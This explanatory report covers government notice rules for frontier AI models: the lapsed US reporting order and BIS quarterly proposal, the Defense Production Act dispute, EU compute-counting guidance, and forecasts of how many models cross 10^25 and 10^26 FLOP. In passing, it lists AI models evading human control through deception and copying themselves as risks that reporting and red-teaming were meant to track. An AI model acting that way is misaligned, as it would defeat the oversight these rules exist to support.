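# Advance notice to governments of large AI training runs and model releases

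## What is advance notice of an AI model, and why would a government want it?

Advance notice of an AI model is information that a developer gives a government before, or soon after, it trains or releases a very capable model. Some governments require it by law and others only ask for it. The duty usually covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The United States imposed such a duty by executive order in 2023 and later withdrew it. The European Union has had one in force since August 2025. In June 2026, a new US order called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies can show the government a model shortly before release.

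A developer that has notified a government may carry on with its plans, whereas under a licensing rule it would have to wait for an official's approval.

### How developers make and release a large model

A model passes through several stages, and a rule can require notice at any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, each time the model makes an error. Pre-training takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad abilities that is not yet ready for customers.

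Post-training comes next. The developer trains the base model on narrower material, rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others, and alternates between training and testing until the results are good enough. Post-training used to be a small addition to a large pre-training run. By early 2026, the report found, capability gains were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, more than from size. A rule that covers only pre-training can therefore miss part of what makes a model capable.

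The company may then use the model itself, which is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often use versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, and that an internal system may have permission to change code or launch new training runs. External deployment, making the model available to outsiders, takes two main forms. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw them as it could by shutting down an API. Developers also keep adjusting models after release, so the version a government heard about may differ from the one people are using months later.

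### What FLOP and FLOP/s measure

Many notice rules depend on how much arithmetic went into training. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares computation to an abacus, where the number of FLOP is the number of times the beads move. Floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast they move.

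The two are related by simple multiplication:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × FLOP/s that each chip sustains × seconds of training

A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, runs at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It would perform 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster half the size would take about 58 days. A rule about models therefore uses FLOP, which measures the total computation in a training run, while a rule about data centres may use FLOP/s, which measures how fast the hardware runs.

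*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. Legal thresholds in this field are often set at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

### Publishing, notifying, testing and licensing

Public debate often fails to distinguish between four duties that require quite different things of a company. Suppose a developer, Halden, plans to train a model from March to June and release it in September.

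Under a duty to publish, in September Halden posts a document on its website describing the model's risks, the tests Halden ran and the safeguards it added. Officials read it on the same day as journalists and competitors, and Halden leaves out whatever it would not want a competitor to see. New York and California have rules of this type. From January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, large developers in New York must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports on their models.

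Under a duty to notify, Halden writes to a named agency in February, stating how much computation it plans to use, where the chips are and how it will protect the weights from theft. The letter is confidential, so it can go into more detail than a public document. Halden starts training in March whether or not anyone has replied. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also contains a notification duty, but it begins later than Halden's. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify from when its model meets the legal condition, or from when it becomes known that the model will. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also distinguishes what the Act makes companies tell the public from the further disclosures they owe to governments.

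A testing duty would require Halden to give government evaluators access to the finished model in August, so that they can run their own experiments instead of relying on Halden's description. The current American version is voluntary and comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

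Under a licensing system, Halden would need an agency's approval before releasing the model in September or, in stricter versions, before beginning training in March. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a system in detail, run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration. The agency would follow every model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 FLOP through five phases, from the first idea to the period after release.

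Actual laws mix these duties. California's statute requires companies to publish safety frameworks and submit quarterly summaries of internal use. Kwon and Casper note that these summaries give officials a confidential account of the risks but not the underlying test data.

### The parts of a notification rule

The drafters of a notification rule have to settle six matters. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses most of them, and existing laws provide examples of the rest.

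| Part of the rule | Main choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who must notify | All developers or only large ones; perhaps also data-centre owners and cloud providers | New York's registration duty falls on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reports |
| Trigger | Training compute, measured capability, or the size of the company | Sexton gives 10^25 FLOP for the EU and 10^26 for California and New York |
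| Timing | Before training, on crossing a threshold, before release, or afterwards | Two weeks, in the European Commission's text |
| Content | Plans, security measures, test results, incidents | For coming training runs, Kolt and colleagues list architecture, compute, data and training objectives |
| Recipient | One agency, or several with different expertise | Providers in the EU notify the Commission |
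| What may follow | Filing, questions, government tests, or an attempt to stop the model | The US scheme allows access before release but no licensing, according to Taft |

The timing of a notice limits what can trigger it and what it can contain. Before training starts, a developer knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, but not what the model will be able to do. Belfield observes that people often learn of a capability only after training or even after deployment. A rule that requires notice before training must therefore rely on compute or the size of the company, and the notice can contain only plans and forecasts. Notice given after testing provides far better information, but by then the weights exist and somebody could steal them. A government that wants both early warning and test results has to ask for more than one notice.

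Who receives the notice matters as much as what it contains. Kolt and colleagues want an agency that can keep secrets, understand the technical material and act on it impartially. They suspect that no single body will have all the relevant expertise, so they would send reports about cyberattack capabilities to a cybersecurity agency and those about dangerous biology to a biosecurity agency. Proposals now go well beyond requiring companies to file notices. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

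### The case for notice

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July, made an early and influential case for advance notice. Its 24 contributors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that models spread quickly. It called for registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what was coming, along with safety standards and a way to enforce them. It argued that licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified.

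Reduced to its premises, the argument for notice runs as follows:

1. Governments cannot observe the training of a model from outside.
2. Some risks call for preparation that has to begin before release.
3. Only a few companies train frontier models.
4. So a duty to notify would give officials time to prepare, at a small total cost.

Before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of an advanced model only when the company announced it, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Belfield adds that some companies chose to tell officials earlier. The problem is worse for models that a company keeps to itself, since these produce no user reports, outside research or press coverage. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial protocols before they begin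 testing. Training is partly visible because it needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. But an official can know where a data centre is without knowing which model its chips are training or what the company's tests have shown.

Computer security offers the clearest example of why governments need time to prepare. In spring 2026, Sexton reports, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their newest models to selected organisations because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The delay gave defenders a chance to repair their systems first. A government with notice could organise similar work for hospitals or power companies. It has fewer options after release. When Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them on several public websites within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. Barnett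 (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that this is hard to reverse because a cluster of only a few chips can run a finished frontier model, though training it may take 10,000 or 100,000, and no state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

All this supports notice before release more strongly than notice before training. An agency that hears only of a planned run does not yet know whether to prepare for a cyber risk, a biological one or neither. It can, however, usefully examine security against theft at that stage. Anderljung and colleagues gave the risk of theft as one reason to begin oversight during development, and another was that companies use models internally long before they sell them.

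The number of developers involved is small, but it depends on when and how they are counted. Belfield expected governments to deal with five to ten very large companies, each making one or two frontier training runs a year, and expected compliance to cost them a small fraction of what the model cost. In May 2026, Sexton counted seven frontier models from seven laboratories. One laboratory was French and one Chinese, so no government could reach all seven through the companies in its own territory. The number may grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that let smaller developers do more with fewer resources, such as distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and training spread across several sites. Belfield concedes that better algorithms or advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling.

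One objection to advance notice is that some developers may lack the staff and money to collect and document what a government asks for, a burden that falls hardest on small firms. Companies also fear for their trade secrets, since a government file on unreleased models would be valuable to competitors and spies. Kolt and colleagues count both leaks and interception among the obstacles to reporting. Others expect notification to lead gradually to licensing, and they have some grounds for this. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to feel bound to follow even the voluntary American review, and Belfield, who favours regulation, sketches a path from notification to compulsory risk assessment and then to prior approval. Finally, the agency that receives a notice may be unable to protect it, understand it or act on it, in which case the developer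 has spent staff time and money without gaining the government any time.

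## What did the first US reporting rule require, and what became of it?

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the largest AI models. The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly notices. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold.

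### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined this as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, its weights), learned from broad data and worked in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

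Developers had to keep the government informed about three subjects:

- **Training.** Current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it.
- **Weights.** Who owned the model weights, who held them, and what protected them.
- **Red-team results.** What testers found when they attacked the model in search of flaws, and what the company did about it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim rule did not require them to run such tests. Section 4.2 set no safety standard for models and gave the department no power to delay a training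 run or a release.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Integer operations counted as well as floating-point ones, so developers could not avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes or proteins, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. This fitted poorly with the order's own definition, which required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. A specialised biology model is trained on narrow data by design and may have far fewer parameters.

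The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model on it. This applied to clusters that were housed in one data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and capable of a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The order also told the department to propose requiring cloud providers to report on foreign customers who trained large models.

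### How the thresholds fit together

At its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the threshold would reach the model threshold in under two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Real clusters run well below their maximum speed, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the same cluster needs about 29 days. The order's cluster threshold therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. The owner of a cluster half that size could train one in about two months, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

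The gap was much wider for biological models. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of capacity, performs 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes. A cluster with a thousandth of that capacity would take 29 days, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. Officials could therefore have learned very little from a list of large clusters about where someone might train a reportable biological model, and would have had to rely on the developer to report it.

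### The quarterly system proposed in September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rule would have worked as follows:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new cluster above the hardware threshold. The notice covers the past quarter and plans for the next six months.
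2. BIS replies with questions, which the company must answer within 30 calendar days. They cover the order's three subjects and any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.
3. If a notice or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for longer.
5. A company with nothing further to report must confirm this every quarter, and may stop after seven quarters in a row.

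In the earlier example, Halden trains its model from March to June and releases it in September. Its notice of 15 October the previous year would cover plans up to 15 April, so the government would learn of the run about four and a half months before it began. After Halden's notice of 15 July, BIS could ask for the test results and, if it asked promptly, receive them in August.

Any run that a company planned well in advance would appear in a notice three to six months before it started, but a run decided on late could begin before BIS was told. If Halden decided on 16 January to begin training the following week, it could wait until 15 April to tell BIS, because the proposal required no extra notice between the quarterly dates. The proposal also did not require a separate notice when a company released a model.

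BIS also changed several of the order's technical conditions:

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a cluster | One data centre | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster performance | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Biological models | Trigger at 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
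| Future activity | An intent to develop a model | Plans for the next six months |

Without the location condition, a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster over neighbouring buildings if the network between them was fast enough. The higher network speed requirement, however, excluded some clusters that the order had covered. Leaving out sparsity, a chip feature that raises the advertised speed by skipping multiplications by zero, gave owners a single, lower figure to compare with the threshold. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, because a company that counted it as one could have halved its reported total. The order had not defined "training", and BIS said it included fine-tuning as well as pre-training.

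BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. At the time, the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time.

SIIA (2024), a software trade association, told BIS that quarterly reports would impose significant operational burdens, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), also concerned about the burden, asked for annual reports instead. BIS gave no breakdown of its 5,000-hour estimate, so outsiders could not check it, but even several times that many hours would be a modest burden for companies able to train at this scale. Annual reporting would also have defeated much of the rule's purpose, because a company could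 plan, train and release a model between reports.

Other commenters objected to the rule's design. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticized the use of computing thresholds. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, wanted the rule to go further. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, he asked for fuller reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of large collections of chips. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called on BIS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it abused the law it was based on.

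### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

That law was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry towards military needs. Section 705 allows the president to demand information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS normally uses this power to survey particular industries. It had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to LawAI's mid-2024 legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

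BIS said in the proposal that makers of military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that general-purpose models could improve all these products. It argued that the government therefore needed to know who was building such models, whether those developers needed support, whether the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also said the government had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who used similar models.

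Republican officials and free-market researchers argued that the Act did not give the government this power. Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary in February 2024 that the Act allowed the government to promote production, not to regulate a new technology. Critics made their fullest public case at a House hearing that March, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, gave three reasons why the Act could not support section 4.2. The United States already led the world in AI, so there was no threat to supply. The reports would not increase production. And the president could not use an old statute to act before Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI. Nancy Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, also worried about security,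 because hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's own email the year before and the department now wanted to hold the secrets of the most powerful AI systems.

Some of the criticism misdescribed the order. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the hearing that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, but section 4.2 required them only to report results. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had earlier warned of a move towards a permission-based system. Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the department was gathering information, not running an approval process, as Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported, and the text of the order supports him.

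Supporters at the hearing relied mostly on a political argument. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, both argued that the president had acted because Congress had not. That may explain why the White House turned to the Act, but an existing statute does not grant broader powers because Congress fails to pass a new one.

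In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) made a more careful legal case against section 4.2. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad but argues that any information the government demands must serve the Act's purpose of securing the supply of critical goods for national defence. AI was not in short supply. Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a statute as granting powers of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly meant it to.

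Mehra's evidence that the reporting duty served vague social goals is weak. The passages Mehra quotes, about labelling AI content, discrimination and lost jobs, come from the order's opening statements of policy. Section 4.2 gives its own purpose, which is the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI for uses that include national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The argument about supply is harder to dismiss. Asking how well a company guards its weights fits naturally into a survey of possible defence suppliers, but asking whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon fits less well. BIS could justify that second question only by arguing that the defence industry had to prepare for such attacks.

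The LawAI memorandum called the main public objections "legally dubious" but found two features of the scheme unusual. The government was using section 705 aggressively in peacetime, and it wanted reports indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. Lawfare, a legal publication, published a related argument that Congress had intended only a marginal role for the part of the Act containing section 705. These arguments suggest that Commerce had a stronger legal basis for a single survey than for permanent quarterly reporting. No court ever settled the question. Nobody had sued by the time LawAI published its memorandum, and the order lasted only about six more months.

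### What the government collected, and what happened next

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, relevant models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said publicly that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model, and share the safety results. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order, recorded her remark. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers now had to report their test results and their large clusters.

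BIS confirmed in its September proposal that it had collected information through the survey, but how much it learned is unknown. The Stanford researchers noted that the department had not disclosed which companies had to answer, and at the end of May 2024 they had no conclusive public evidence that it had carried out the duty in full. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing survey answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Since hardly any model in use had crossed 10^26 operations, the answers probably covered plans and security arrangements more than tests of models above the threshold.

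President Trump withdrew the order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary access instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), never took effect. An online tracker of federal rules still lists it as a proposed rule, with comments closed and no effective date.

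The rescission did not repeal section 705, so a later president could order another survey without a new law, as long as Congress kept the Act in force. The extension in force in early 2026 ran to September of that year (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

Rozenshtein was writing about a much more forceful use of the same statute. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which lets the government compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts. Rozenshtein argues that Biden's reporting duty makes it harder for an AI company to claim that the Act does not apply to AI at all, though it does not make every demand under the Act lawful.

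## How is training compute counted, and how is a threshold chosen?

Executive Order 14110 did not define "training", and the same difficulty arises with every rule that relies on compute. A developer needs a method for estimating total training compute and a list of which computations to count. The government has to choose a threshold and decide what to do when ordinary models start to exceed it.

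### Two ways of estimating training compute

One method starts from the size of the model and its training data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, and the training procedure then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward step takes about four. This gives a simple formula:

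C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a convenient historical example because Meta published the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula ignores some computation that grows with the length of each text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared the formula with a more detailed calculation that allowed for the very long texts in about 5% of Llama's training. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% more than the formula.

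Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N includes only these active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token has an N of 50 billion. Training it takes a twentieth of the compute that a fully active model of the same size would need for the same data.

The other method is the hardware multiplication from the first section, with each chip's sustained speed split into its peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak it achieves:

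C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The earlier cluster of 100,000 chips fits this formula if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and runs at 40% utilisation. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates could therefore estimate only that this run used between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The outsider would also need to know the number format, since chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

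The two methods rarely agree exactly. Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4 across 23 models for which both were possible. They wanted developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are less strict and allow a developer to use any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions.

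This makes little difference for a model several times over the threshold, but it can determine whether a model close to the threshold counts as above it. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. If the two methods gave 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, the developer would have some freedom to choose the figure it preferred, although its internal records should usually provide a better answer than an outsider's estimate could.

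### What goes into the total

The figure for Llama covers only pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added perhaps 1% to Llama's total, so leaving it out was reasonable in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. As this share grows, the rules on whether to count it matter more.

In reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and learns from the results, the compute total can depend heavily on which steps are counted. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A regulator that counted only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both steps, because the moves were useful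 only for training that program.

The EU AI Act says that the total includes activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material that another model, or an earlier version of the same one, has produced. The European Commission turned this into a general rule, that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then worked through particular cases:

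| Activity | Counted? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes | Includes pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Includes samples the developer throws away |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Merging or reusing existing weights | Yes | The compute that produced those weights counts |
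| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model but do not improve it |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | Applies even if the same company trained it |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No | Such reward models guide reinforcement learning |

The Commission's list has no separate entry for reinforcement learning. At least part of the compute used for it counts, because it updates the model's parameters. The general rule also appears to cover the compute used to generate the model's answers for its own training.

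The treatment of distillation leaves a large gap. Suppose Halden, the developer in the earlier examples, has a model with a trillion active parameters that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It uses this model to write a trillion tokens of private training text, at two operations per parameter per token. It then trains a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on those tokens and 19 trillion others:

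- Writing the text: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training the smaller model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller model's total is 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just over half the EU threshold, even though it learned from a model whose training compute was 30 times the threshold. If Halden published the trillion tokens, it could also leave out the compute used to generate them.

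A practical reason to exclude the parent model's training is that, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably work out how much of one model's training compute ends up as capability in another. They also recommend leaving out abandoned experiments, which they compare to the insights developers take from earlier research.

Erben and colleagues differ from the Commission on how to count compute for models built from existing parts. If a company combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission would add all ten, giving 10^26. Adding them makes it harder to hide compute by splitting it between components, but may overstate what the combined model can do.

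A developer also cannot restart the count by releasing a new version. The European Commission treats everything the same company does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run, including work done after release, as part of one life cycle. If Halden pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then made two updates of 6 × 10^23 each, the second update would take it over the threshold. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

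### When one company modifies another's model

The European Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new model, with the legal duties that follow, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, the new model falls into that class too, and its provider must notify the Commission.

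A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For other models it is about 3.3 × 10^22, a third of the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission generally begins to treat a model as general-purpose. A company modifying Llama without knowing its training compute would face a limit about a quarter of the one for a company that knew it.

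The Commission chose a fraction because modifying a larger model takes more compute. By the 6ND formula, training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. California's legislature had chosen a fixed amount in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records that the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The two approaches give almost the same limit for an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP. For one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the European limit rises to about 1.7 × 10^26, while the Californian limit would have stayed at 3 × 10^25.

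The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Much smaller modifications can still affect a model's performance. The research institute Ai2 used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in one stage of building its Tülu 405B model from Llama, teaching it which of two answers people would prefer. That is about one twenty-five-thousandth of the amount that would have made Ai2 a provider under this rule, yet the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2, according to Erben and colleagues. If two companies modified a model one after the other, each adding 30%, both would stay below the limit.

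### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are round numbers that lawmakers set near the training compute of the largest models of 2023. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at either level. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models that existed when it was drafting the AI Act. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the training compute of published models, estimates that GPT-4 used only about twice that amount.

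The American threshold of 10^26 was meant to cover the next generation of models. The first model to exceed it in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). By then the order was no longer in force.

The European Commission has explained its lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, more fully. The AI Act suggests that a general-purpose model has at least a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and it chose a round number within that range. The threshold depended on which models officials used as examples. The Commission had proposed a different figure during consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its original examples, which universities and non-profit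 groups had trained for research, did not represent the models the law was meant to cover.

The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is large in practice. Making both the model and its training data about 3.2 times larger increases compute tenfold. The cluster of 100,000 chips that needs 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^25 in about three days. According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

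Hardware has also made the lower figure much easier to reach. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Each would exceed the EU threshold. The site could instead complete four or five runs of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold worked best when it covered only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 in its July 2025 guidelines, although the Act lets it raise it.

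### How many models will exceed the thresholds?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a detailed forecast of how many models each threshold would catch. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it set a performance record, cost over $1 million to train or had more than a million monthly users. Their method has four steps:

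1. Project the total compute available for AI. They assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3.
2. Set aside the share that goes to training released models. They assumed 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models, research experiments and other uses.
3. Estimate the largest training run of each year, which they assumed would take between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
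4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.

They ran this simulation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
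|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models above 10^25 also rises each year in the median forecast, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, so an agency that hired enough staff for the first year's notices would soon need more people.

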